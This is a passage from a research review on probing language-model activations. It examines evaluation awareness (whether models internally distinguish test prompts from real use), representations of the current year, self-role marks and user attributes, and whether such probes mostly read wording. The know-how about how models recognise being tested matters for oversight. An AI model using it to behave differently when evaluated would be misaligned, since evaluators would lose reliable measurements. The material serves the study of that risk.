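The sixth model, Nemotron3-49B, does peak in its first few layers. Heidari and colleagues tried both readings on it, with these approximate AUROCs:

| Reading position | Earliest layers | Middle and late layers |
|---|---|---|
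| Last token | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.55 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

At the last token, the two kinds of prompt separate well in the early layers and then not at all in later ones. With averaging, the separation is weak in the early layers and stronger from the middle onward, but the sign is reversed, so tests score as real use and vice versa. Heidari and colleagues suggest that the model's later training may have spread the signal over many tokens, but they leave the question open. The information may still be there at the last token despite the drop to 0.5, because each layer's direction is computed from just 16 pairs and a poor direction can miss a real difference.

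The reversed sign is a reason to doubt that the averaged score measures evaluation awareness in the middle layers. Heidari and colleagues chose a cut-off to separate real conversations from school mathematics problems and questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When they applied it to MASK, the middle and late layers did worse than chance. A score that tracked whether a prompt is a test would put all three benchmarks on the same side of real conversations, but this score puts MASK on the opposite side from the other two. It more likely reflects some other difference between the sources, such as length or style.

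The peak also depends on how researchers treat the sign. In Nemotron3-49B with averaging, the highest AUROC is in the early layers, but the greatest distance from 0.5 is in the middle and late ones. Manek reports the layer with the highest AUROC, whereas Chaudhary and colleagues use the distance from 0.5, so they would place this model's peak at different depths even with identical activations. The sign in Manek's results is also odd, because the direction points from real use toward tests but Manek counts real use as the positive class. Taken literally, an AUROC of 0.873 therefore means that real prompts usually lie further toward the "test" end than tests do. Any layer where the direction works as intended has an AUROC below 0.5 and can never be the peak. The choice of measure doesn't seem to affect the peak of Qwen2.5-32B, which both studies found at layer 2.

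### The same model at four stages of training

Model families differ in architecture, training data and later fine-tuning, and Manek acknowledges that comparing families can't separate these factors. Heidari and colleagues instead compared training checkpoints within Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They probed the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions at four stages: as base models, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and after training to reason at length. Size and architecture stay the same across each version's checkpoints, so any change in the profile comes from training.

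Both base models already separated tests from real use at some layers. The scores jumped at supervised fine-tuning and showed no consistent trend after that. Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe directions at the best layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity among the three later stages was at least 0.998. Between the base model and the later stages, it was 0.72 for the smaller version and 0.83 for the larger one. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have adjusted and strengthened a direction that was already there.

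These results concern the strength and direction of the signal more than its depth. Heidari and colleagues describe the curves after fine-tuning as generally higher than the base model's and don't report that the peak moved. In the survey by Nayan and colleagues, by contrast, the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model often peak far apart, at 0.98 and 0.34 for Gemma-3-12B. Reading position could explain the difference, because Nayan and colleagues average over tokens and Heidari and colleagues read the last one. Probing the Olmo checkpoints both ways on the same prompts would test this.

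## The view that the date and the model's own role are held in different ways

The evidence so far concerns one situational fact, whether a prompt is a test. Other situational facts come from different sources. Training data provides a rough estimate of the present year, the formatting around each message shows which messages are the model's own, and the model's name comes from fine-tuning or a system message. A network could easily represent these facts at different layers and in different ways, in which case no single depth would apply to situational information as a whole.

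The case for this view comes from separate studies of different facts. The two most detailed, one on the date and one on the model's role in a conversation, edit activations as well as read them, so they can show which layers affect the output.

### The year a model implies and the year it states

A model's choice of verb can show which year it treats as the present. After "In 1960 there" it will usually continue with "was", and after "In 2090 there" with "will" or "is". Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used this pattern in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* to define an implied year, the first year at which the present and future forms (is, are, will) become more probable than the past forms (was, were). Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. The stated year is the one a model gives when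 asked directly, averaged over ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?"

The stated year becomes reliable only with fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the answers of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, every answer was 2023. The implied year was already close to 2023 by then, so judging by its outputs, the finished model seems to have a single estimate of the current year.

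### Swapping part of an activation between two prompts

To find out where the implied year comes from, van Adrichem and colleagues used interchange interventions, which copy part of an activation from one prompt into the processing of another:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "In 2090 there", and save the activation at one layer above the last token of the year.
2. Run it on a base prompt, such as "In 1960 there", and stop at the same layer and token.
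3. Replace the base activation's score along one direction with the source's score, and leave the rest of the activation alone.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and check whether the verb now suits 2090.

With $x$ for the base activation, $y$ for the source activation and $v$ for a direction of length 1, the third step is

$$x' = x + \big((y - x)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Suppose again that each activation has only two numbers and that $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). A base activation of (1, 2) scores 2.2 and a source activation of (4, 2) scores 4.0. Adding 1.8 times $v$ to the base gives (2.08, 3.44), which also scores 4.0 and keeps the base's component at right angles to $v$.

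Distributed alignment search finds the direction by adjusting $v$ over many pairs of prompts until the swap produces the right tense as often as possible. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained it on 20,480 pairs, with years from 1000 to 4000, and tested it on 1,024 others. A successful swap shows that later layers respond to the direction, which a probe score can't show.

In OLMo2-7B, which has 32 layers, the swap worked at layers 4 to 22, a relative depth of about 0.13 to 0.69. Random directions gave the right tense in 14% of pairs, which equals the share of pairs where both prompts call for the same tense. The method never worked in a copy of the model with random weights.

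Both ends of this range have a plausible explanation. At the lower end, OLMo2 splits "2002" into the tokens "200" and "2", and the final digit doesn't identify a year until attention has brought in the other three. This limit is probably not sharp, since in one of the control experiments the swap also worked every time at layers 1 and 2. At the upper end, the model has to choose the verb at the token "there", so a change above the year comes too late once attention has carried the information to that token. Switching off parts of the network gave results consistent with this, shifting the tense most in the early layers above the year and in the late layers above the final token.

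The direction's meaning also changes with depth. When the source was a sum such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is", in which 1789 is not a date, the swap still worked at least 91% of the time at layers 1 to 8, but only 35% of the time by layer 22. Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that the early layers respond to any number that looks like a year and that the direction becomes specific to dates later. Every number in these sums would be a past date if read as a year, so the control only tests swaps toward the past.

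The swap moves information about the year named in the prompt, or perhaps only about whether that year counts as past, so this result does not show that the current year is represented at layers 4 to 22. The present matters here as the point at which the verb changes tense, and the model may store that point in the weights that turn a year into a tense. In that case, no activation at any layer would represent "it is now 2024".

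### No fixed place for the stated year

There is no year in a question such as "What is the current year?", so there is nothing comparable to swap. Van Adrichem and colleagues instead used knockouts, in which they set the output of attention or of the MLP to zero in five consecutive layers at one token and measured how much the model's preference for a prefix such as "202" changed. They used four wordings, which prompted the model for today's date or the current year, each as a question and as a label to complete. They tried each wording with ten different introductions.

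The same tokens and layers tended to matter within one wording, but they changed across wordings, and no location mattered in all four. The first token of the prompt often had the largest effect even when it was unrelated to time, probably because many attention heads attend to the first token by default.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the stated year, because the four questions about the date differ from one another much more than the sentences used to find the implied year. Those sentences all followed one pattern, and the only variation was to put it in capitals. Even that lowered the swap's success rate to between 39% and 74% at layers 4 to 22. If the researchers had also looked for the implied year in sentences like "The party was fun in 2024", its location might have changed too.

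### Changing one year without the other

The better evidence that the two years are separate comes from attempts to change them in versions of OLMo2-1B:

| Method | Stated year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the year in the system message | correct for 94.6% of 351 target years | correct for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on text with shifted years | within one year of the target in all eight models | on target in one of eight |
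| Editing weights to change the stated year | on target in all eight cases | stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Editing weights to change the implied year | stayed at 2022 or 2023 | within six years of the target in all eight cases |

The prompting result comes from a model whose fine-tuning data included a system message with the year. When the message named different years between 1900 and 2250, the implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030. The model could repeat the date it had read, but that date had almost no effect on its grammar.

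The two kinds of weight editing are the most convincing evidence, because each changed the year it targeted and left the other almost unchanged. If both years depended on one stored fact, at least one of the edits should have changed both. However, the edits don't suggest a difference in depth, since the one for the implied year covered layers 7 to 10 and the one for the stated year was at layer 10. The two years seem to rely on different mechanisms in overlapping layers.

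The separation is also less clear in other models. When the system message gave the year, Qwen3.5-27B stated it correctly every time, and its implied year matched it 53.3% of the time. In Gemma3-4B, the implied year matched the message more often than the stated year did (39.9% against 23.1%). These scores count only exact matches, so a model that shifted its implied year most of the way to the target would still score zero.

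### The mark on a model's own messages

A chat template puts a short header before each message to show whether it comes from the system, the user or the assistant. The assistant is the model's own role. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same neutral text in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the resulting activations. The content was identical, so any difference had to come from the role or its formatting. In their account, the activation at a given layer and token is a sum, with one more term for an assistant message than for the same text in another role:

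$$a_{\text{assistant}} \approx c + u + \varepsilon_{\text{assistant}}, \qquad a_{\text{other}} \approx c + \varepsilon_{\text{other}}.$$

Here $c$ is the content, which is the same in every role, $u$ is an offset that appears only on the model's own messages, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. If $u$ is large enough, the user and system versions of a text should lie close together, with the assistant version further away.

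To test this, they divided the distance between the user and system versions by the average distance from the assistant version to the other two:

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}.$$

If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 8 from each, $R_A$ is 0.25. With the user version as the odd one out, the ratio is 8/5, or 1.6. A layer counts as carrying the mark if $R_A$ is the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80% of 75 texts. The researchers measured this on the message itself and at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. A model counts as having the mark only if some layer after the first third of the network carries it.

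By this standard, 13 of 25 open models have the mark. In Qwen3.8-27B it appears at all 64 layers and in all 75 texts. It is already present after the first layer, where the ratio on the message text is 0.26. The embeddings of the words "assistant", "user" and "system" are about equally far apart, with a ratio of 0.98.

Even among models with the role mark, its extent varies. It covers 25 of 36 layers in gpt-oss-120b when measured on the message text, and 17 of 64 in Granite-4.1-30B, where it is absent from the last third. OLMo-2-7B doesn't meet the standard, because the few layers that carry the mark are all among its first 11. A rough comparison with the date in this model supports the view, since the direction for the implied year works up to layer 22, well past the last layer with the role mark. However, the two studies used different methods, and Li and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned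 version.

### Role or formatting

Many chat templates add more than the role word to assistant messages. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before the text of an earlier assistant message. Every token in the message can attend to that block, so the block alone could make the activations differ.

Li and colleagues removed this detail of the template as a check. With reasoning mode off, the mark on the message text shrank from 64 layers to nine, all in the first fifth of the network, and it disappeared from the last token of the prompt. When they asked the model who had written the message, the probability of "you" for its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning mode on, the mark remained at 51 layers on the message text, and the model identified 63% of its own messages as its own. The result of 64 out of 64 layers therefore depends heavily on this detail.

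The same detail may explain much of the difference between models. According to the study's list of templates, ten of the 13 models with the mark have something extra before the text of an earlier assistant message, while at least nine of the 12 models without the mark have nothing there. Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, has an extra token after the message, where the message's tokens can't attend to it. This model shows the mark at no layer on the message text but at all 80 layers at the end of the prompt, as expected if the extra token is responsible.

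This also weakens Li and colleagues' suggestion that training produced the mark in Qwen3.8-27B. They compare that model with the earlier Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which share its architecture, and find the mark only in the newest. However, the three models' templates also differ. With reasoning off and without its empty block, Qwen3.8-27B has the mark at nine early layers, similar to 13 for Qwen3.5-27B and six for Qwen3.6-27B.

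Formatting can't be the whole explanation. Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have the mark even though their templates add only the role word. When the researchers blocked attention to the added tokens in the two gpt-oss models, the share of its own messages that the larger model attributed to itself fell only from 97% to 94%, while the smaller model's share fell from 77% to 61%.

### Removing the mark

Seven of the 25 models could recognize their own messages when asked "Who wrote the message before this question?", and all seven had the mark. If the mark and recognition were unrelated, the probability that all seven would have it is 0.004. Six other models had the mark but didn't recognize their messages.

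Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven models, testing Qwen3.8-27B both with and without reasoning. The edit works like the year swap, except that it uses eight directions per layer and applies to every layer at once. To remove the mark, they gave an assistant message the scores the same text has when it is a user message. The models then claimed at most 7% of their own messages, but they could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers. Editing random directions had much less effect.

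The reverse edit, which gives a user message the scores of an assistant message, was less consistent. It closed 65% of the gap between the two kinds of message in Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, but only 9% in GLM-5.3-Flash.

The researchers argue that this reverse edit counts against the formatting explanation, because the edited user message contains no added tokens. This argument isn't very strong, since the scores come from a run that did contain them. The copied difference could represent "an empty reasoning block came before this text" as easily as "this message is mine". The edits do show that the models use the difference, whatever produces it.

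The edits also show roughly where the models use the mark. The researchers repeated them in windows of eight layers in the two gpt-oss models and both modes of Qwen3.8-27B. The edits worked mainly before the last third of the network, and mainly at the tokens that close the message. In the last third the mark is still present, but changing it has little effect on the answer. By then, attention had probably already carried the role information to the final tokens of the prompt, from which the model answers. The edits never touched those tokens.

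### Role, authorship and name

A deployed assistant's earlier messages are in the assistant role, were written by the model, and come from a speaker with a certain name. These three facts usually occur together, but they don't have to. Li and colleagues wrote their texts themselves, so their mark records whose turn a message occupies, regardless of who wrote it. By contrast, *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, defines self-recognition as attributing a text to its author from regularities in the writing, without any memory of having written it.

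Role and authorship have separate effects on a model's predictions. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct its own answers and those of four other models, and measured how uncertain it was about each next token. It was less uncertain when reading its own answers, whether they appeared as assistant messages, as user messages or without chat formatting. The assistant format lowered the uncertainty further. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, the effect of authorship first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the assistant role. After preference training, it appeared in all three formats.

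An influential early account of authorship by layer is from 2024. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, showed the model single texts and asked whether it had written them. It did so only moderately well, with 52% to 66% correct on four datasets. From cases it got right, they computed a contrastive direction between its own texts and human ones, and they found that different layers played different parts:

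- At layers 4 to 6 of 32, the activations of the text matched the direction most closely. This happened even without a question about authorship, and also in the base model, which couldn't do the task.
- From layer 14 to layer 16, the direction's score at the output token became strongly correlated with the model's answer. This happened only in the chat model.
- Steering worked best at layer 16. Removing the direction there lowered the share of texts the model claimed from about 50% to under 30%, while removing it at later layers had no effect.

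Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that early layers pick up features of the writing and middle layers turn them into a decision. If so, even this one fact is represented at two or more depths, about 0.15 for the evidence and 0.5 for the judgment.

The process appears to happen somewhat earlier in a larger model. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is much better at the task, and reports that the critical layers seem to be the first 20 to 30 of 80. Steering those layers could make the model claim or deny having written almost any text. The effect came mainly from steering the tokens before the text, and steering only the text never made the model claim human writing as its own. A probe that reads only the text would therefore miss much of what determines the model's answer.

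The layer hardly matters for separating a model's own writing from human writing. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained linear classifiers on news summaries of one or two sentences. Without access to the prompt, the classifiers reached an AUROC of at least 0.985 in four models, and performed about the same at every layer after the first. But they compare one model with human writers, so they may detect machine-written text in general rather than that model's writing in particular. Ackerman and Panickssery had found that Llama3-8b-Instruct could barely tell its own writing from that of other chat models once texts were of equal length. The classifiers also average over tokens, so they may depend largely on word choice.

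### Names and personas

The layerwise evidence on a model's name is thinner. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied Gemma-3-4B-IT with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few directions from a large learned set. They looked for directions that brought out the assistant's identity or behaviour when used for steering, and found different kinds at the three layers they examined:

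| Layer (of 34) | Directions found | Examples of what they bring out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | being an AI or a language model; stepping out of a role to comment on it |
| 17 | 5 | typical habits, such as offering help and comforting the user |
| 22 | 2 | being Gemma, a language model made by Google |

The model's general identity thus seems to come before its name, which appears at a relative depth of about 0.65. But the evidence for the name is a single direction, and the study examined only three layers, so the name could first appear anywhere after layer 17. The study's strict filters might also have excluded an earlier direction for the name.

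The same experiments show that "the model's name" can mean either the name from training or one assigned in the prompt. Some system messages told Gemma that it was a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot or a dog called Poppy. The direction for "Gemma" remained active in 11% to 68% of the answers, depending on the persona, so both names can be active at once. An assigned name can be read at depth 0 from the token that states it, whereas the name from training has to come from the weights, so a depth profile for one doesn't apply to the other.

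A persona's name enters with the prompt, but its effects on the rest of the model's processing appear in later layers. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) used the system message to give Llama 3.1 8B different personas and compared how the model represented about 9,500 common words on a political axis and on an axis from good to bad. In the earliest layers, the two axes were only weakly related, and the relation was similar for all personas. Opposing patterns for different personas emerged by about half depth and then grew stronger. Seven other models showed a similar progression across layers.

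*Steering at the Source* (2026) describes a more abrupt change, in which the structure of persona directions shifts at one specific layer. Steering individual layers suggested that a few attention modules there produce the persona's style. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that the default assistant persona also has its own direction, and that conversation can move a model away from it. These studies measure different consequences of a persona, so the depths they find may differ.

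### Whether a fact at every layer has a depth

It is hard to assign a depth to a fact that is readable at all 64 layers. Such cases are likely because information added early to the residual stream can persist to the end. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case in three code models, where linear probes could identify the programming language of a piece of code almost perfectly at nearly every layer. The researchers concluded that this probe was of little use for choosing a layer to analyse, and used a probe for the code's meaning instead.

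When a result varies little across layers, its peak can give a false impression of depth. G. measured how far the activations under each of 22 personas lay from those of the default assistant, and compared this distance with how often the assistant claimed that persona's writing as its own. The correlation was strongest at layer 5 of 80, at −0.88, but its size was at least 0.74 at every layer, including the first.

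For facts like these, two other depths are more informative: the layer at which the fact first becomes readable, and the last layer at which editing it changes the output. The role mark in Qwen3.8-27B is readable after one layer, and edits to it work mainly in the first two thirds of the network. Edits to the implied year in OLMo2-7B work until layer 22 of 32, also about two thirds of the way through. This similarity counts against the view, at least as a claim about depth. Both edits change earlier tokens, and attention has to move information from those tokens to the end of the prompt before the model can answer. The shared limit may only reflect the layer by which attention has done this, and arbitrary task content in the same position might well have the same limit.

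## The view that probes for audience and test context mostly read wording

Benchmark questions look different from chat messages, and teenagers and pensioners tend to write about different things, so a program that only counts words could often tell each pair apart. On the sceptical view, these differences explain most of the accuracy of probes for audience and test context. A depth profile would then mainly show the layers where a linear probe can pick up vocabulary and layout, which need not be the layers where the model represents its situation.

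### The user dashboard

The best-known audience probes come from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), in which Chen, Wu and colleagues built a chat interface that displays a model's apparent assumptions about its user. They worked with Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They found no conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and economic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900. For example, they told the model in one instruction that the user was male and that the conversation should reflect this.

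To read an attribute, they appended a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" and trained a logistic regression probe on its last token at each layer. At the best layer, the probes' accuracy was 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for economic status.

Chen and colleagues argue that the probes don't simply pick up the raw text, because accuracy generally rises with depth. But accuracy would have to rise even if the probes picked up only individual words from the conversation. The appended sentence always ends in the same token, so a probe on that token can only guess before the first layer, when attention has not yet brought in anything from the conversation.

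They also tried the dashboard on 19 real users. After six turns, its guesses were right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. But all 19 users had a degree, at least 17 were in the "adult" group, and 11 were women, so always guessing an adult woman with a degree would have been right at least 82% of the time.

### The floor and the headroom

In October 2026 Garg measured how well the text alone predicts the dashboard's labels. The method counts words, pairs of adjacent words and strings of two to four characters, gives less weight to common ones, and trains an ordinary classifier on the counts. Its accuracy is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between the two. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

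$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Garg's floors for the dashboard are almost as high as the probe scores. The control probes in the last column are a second set that Chen and colleagues trained for steering. These probes read the end of the user's last message.

| Attribute | Most common class | Floor | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
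| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Economic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Garg sets the ceiling to 1, so the headroom for gender is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. The reading probe scores 0.02 above the floor, so it recovers 0.02/0.08, or a quarter of the headroom (0.27 from the unrounded scores). This share is uncertain because 0.02 is only about ten of the 480 conversations in the validation set. All four reading probes score within the 95% interval of their floor. For education, the share is −0.24. With so little headroom, one or two percentage points change $U$ a great deal, and Garg recommends comparing the raw scores instead.

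The word-count classifier is just as accurate with the user's messages alone as with the whole conversation, so the cues are in what the role-played user writes. Some of these cues are specific to the model that wrote the conversation. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for economic status.

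Some published probes pass this comparison. Garg also looked at probes for whether a statement is true. Probes trained on comparisons between numbers scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, where the word-count classifier was at chance (0.49). Wording learned from the number comparisons didn't help with the translations, so the probes must have picked up something else.

A score below the floor also doesn't show that the model has no representation of its user. All four control probes score below the floor, yet they worked better for steering than the reading probes. Chen and colleagues added the control directions at layers 20 to 29 of 40 and had GPT-4 compare the answers for opposite kinds of user. The answers differed in the intended way for 93% to 100% of the 30 questions per attribute, compared with 80% to 93% for the reading probes. Garg accepts that the model may represent its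 users and claims only that the published accuracies can't establish it.

### Stated attributes and real conversations

Role-played conversations mix explicit statements with stereotypes, so they can't show which of the two a probe picks up. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, made this criticism of the dashboard data and built conversations from templates to separate them. In some, users state an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old"). In others, they say nothing about themselves but mention food, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a group.

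For stated attributes, probes on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters reached 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers, which is unsurprising because a search for the right word would do equally well. Conversations without a stated attribute are more informative. The probes were trained only on introductions, so they couldn't have learned from their labels that clothing design is a stereotypically female hobby. Using these probes and other measures, the researchers found that such topics led all three models to make assumptions about the user, particularly about gender and race. Wording in the probes' training data can't easily explain that result, but the result doesn't show at what depth the assumptions appear, because the researchers averaged the probe results over the last five layers.

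Probes do much worse on real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tested probes on two collections of conversations in which people had reported their own age, gender, education and other attributes. They measured performance with macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives every group equal weight. Their best probes scored about 40 at distinguishing all the groups and about 70 on two groups of equal size, where guessing gives 50. These probes beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers.

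Both studies probed Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, probes can read an attribute perfectly by the middle of the network if the conversation states it, but only barely, and in later layers, if it doesn't. This supports the sceptics' explanation of the dashboard's accuracy, which mostly disappears when conversations aren't written to reveal the user. It also suggests that inferring an attribute takes more layers than reading one, but I would not put much weight on that, because weak scores in a few of many layers could partly be luck.

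A probe might also fail on real conversations because the model's guess about the user is wrong. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using the models' own answers as labels. They asked three models multiple-choice questions about the user after each of some 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts. Probes trained on these conversations reached a macro F1 of 0.70 to 0.72 (out of 1). Probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar cues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the natural conversations. The direction for a stated attribute is thus a poor guide to the direction for an inferred one, and the same may be true of its depth profile. Wording could still account for part of the score of about 0.7, since Holmov and colleagues compared it with random vectors but not with a baseline that uses word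 counts.

### Crossing format with purpose

For test context, the main sceptical evidence is an experiment that Devbunova published in March 2026. In most datasets, tests have a benchmark format and real requests are casual, so a probe can't separate purpose from format. Devbunova filled in the two missing combinations:

| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | questions from MMLU and two other benchmarks | user requests that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions |
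| Casual format | opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

The standard probe learned only from benchmark-format tests and casual requests, which Devbunova matched for length. The paired probe learned from all four groups. Both used logistic regression on the last token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 24 of 32, they classified these shares of the prompts as tests:

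| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-format tests | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark-format requests | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified requests entirely by format. Formality made no difference, because it still classified requests in an academic tone as real use when they lacked the benchmark layout. Its error on benchmark-format requests stayed between 94.3% and 94.6% at all five layers for which Devbunova gives results, from layer 8 to layer 31, so choosing another of these layers wouldn't help. However, Devbunova didn't probe the first eight layers, where a cue from wording should first become readable.

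### What the paired probe learned

The usual reply to the sceptics is that after paired training, in which format no longer predicts the label, the probe classifies nearly all the prompts correctly at every layer reported. Devbunova concludes that the problem lies in the standard training data and that a linear probe can find a signal for context.

But a probe could still classify the paired data by topic instead of by the purpose of the prompt. All the real requests, original or rewritten, come from ShareGPT, and none of the tests do, so the probe could learn what ShareGPT users typically ask about. Rewriting a request as a multiple-choice question changes its layout but keeps its topic. Devbunova tested the paired probe on a random fifth of the same data, so every source appeared in both training and testing.

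The casual tests are the weakest part of the design. Devbunova used only the first line of each MuTual dialogue, without the question that makes it a test, and describes this as an approximation. These lines contain hardly any sign of an evaluation, so a probe that labels them all as tests has more likely learned to recognise lines of dialogue. For the same reason, the standard probe's score of 0% on them is not clearly a mistake.

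It is also debatable whether the standard probe was wrong about the rewritten requests. A question with four lettered options looks like a test, and a model might well take it for one. Nayan and colleagues asked their models to judge 5,733 prompts from the same design. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Devbunova had probed, recognised over 90% of the benchmark-format tests but got almost none of the benchmark-format requests right, which is the same error the standard probe made. Format is a confound when the goal is to find out where a prompt came from, but it may be the evidence the model uses to judge the prompt.

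### Answers, probes and rewritten prompts

The models answered poorly across the whole set. The best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622, from Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, one of the smallest models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 on ordinary transcripts to 0.491. These results show that the models rely on format when they judge a prompt, but they don't come from probes and provide no evidence about depth.

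Nayan and colleagues also ran probes on this set in ten Gemma models, using directions from yes-and-no pairs about evaluation. The best layers averaged 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the same models on the stages_oversight prompts. This small drop is better evidence against the sceptics' view than paired training is. The probes weren't trained on benchmark prompts, so they can't have learned the layout from the benchmark's labels, and a word-count classifier trained on the same pairs would probably be near chance. Nguyen and colleagues' score of 0.816 has the same advantage, since it also came from such pairs. Still, the direction could respond to layout if the model associates that layout with testing. Each of the ten scores is also the best of many layers, whose average is close to 0.5.

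Another reply is that a probe can still work after the prompts are rewritten. Nayan and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe on the original stages_oversight prompts in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. Its AUROC was 0.996 on the originals and at least 0.98 on every rewrite, while the model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338. They conclude that the rewrites disrupt the model's answers but leave its internal representation intact.

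The rewrites are too mild to support this conclusion. One adds an instruction to answer in a certain format and show the reasoning. The other two put a passage before the prompt saying that the assistant is undergoing testing. Each rewrite adds the same text to every prompt and leaves the original topic and format cues, such as the label "Choices:", unchanged. A classifier based on word counts might therefore do just as well on the rewritten prompts. Nayan and colleagues used the same additions when they found stable peak layers in Gemma models, which makes that stability less reassuring. They also paraphrased the prompts in a separate experiment on the models' answers, but their probe results don't cover the paraphrases.

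Sparse autoencoders provide some further support for this view. In Gemma-3-1B-Instruct, one direction had an average activation of 14 to 47 on the casual prompts and below 3 on the benchmark-format ones, whatever their purpose. Another separated real benchmark questions, at 12.3, from everything else, at 1.7 or less, but it may also follow vocabulary. The words most closely tied to it mean "statement" in English, Hindi and Spanish, and many MMLU questions contain a "Statement 1" and a "Statement 2".

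### Why wording favours an early peak

A probe that averages over tokens can already use vocabulary at depth 0. The first few layers then combine neighbouring words into phrases, which can make styles easier to tell apart. Later layers add no new information about the wording, and they mix in information used for other purposes. If a probe relies on wording, its score should therefore rise quickly, peak early and then stay level or decline a little.

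Van Koevering and Field (2026) found a similar profile in *It's How You Ask*. They had GPT-4 write two versions of real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used hedges, tag questions, "we" and warm adjectives, which earlier research associates with women's writing, and the other was more direct. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, probes told the versions apart with an accuracy of 0.962 after the first layer and 0.988 at layer 5 of 28. Accuracy stayed above 0.96 through the last layer, so the position of the peak matters little.

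Accuracy at the embeddings was only about 0.5, which is odd because words like "maybe" and "we" should already have separated the versions there. Van Koevering and Field may have processed that layer differently from the rest.

They also added a name for the sign-off and probed for the name's gender. A list of names would predict this almost perfectly, but the probe reached only 0.717, again at layer 5. A single name has little effect on an average over the whole prompt, whereas hedges and adjectives occur throughout. Averaging therefore favours cues that are spread over many tokens, as benchmark formatting often is.

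A middling AUROC can also come from very obvious wording. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, studied probes for demographic markers such as "he" and "she". When every text had a marker, the AUROC was 1.0 in all six of their models. When only 30% did, it fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the texts in each class has an unmistakable marker and the rest carry no information. A probe then ranks a pair correctly if at least one of the two texts has a marker, and otherwise guesses. The highest possible score is

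$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2},$$

which is 0.755 for $\alpha = 0.3$. By this formula, obvious markers in 39% of the prompts would be enough for the 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues reported. Their own baselines, prompt length and special characters, are too crude to rule this out.

The wording explanation best fits peaks in the first few layers, including those of the large Qwen 2.5 models. It is less convincing for the instruction-tuned models that peak at a relative depth of about 0.4, because a probe could read the same words in much earlier layers.

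### Data that would settle the dispute

Comparing probes with a floor is not enough to correct a depth profile. The floor is the same at every layer, so subtracting it lowers the whole curve and leaves the peak where it was. A variant of Garg's score is more useful here. It trains one probe on the word counts together with a layer's activations, and measures the improvement over the word counts alone:

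$$U_\ell = \frac{\text{score}(\text{words and layer } \ell) - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

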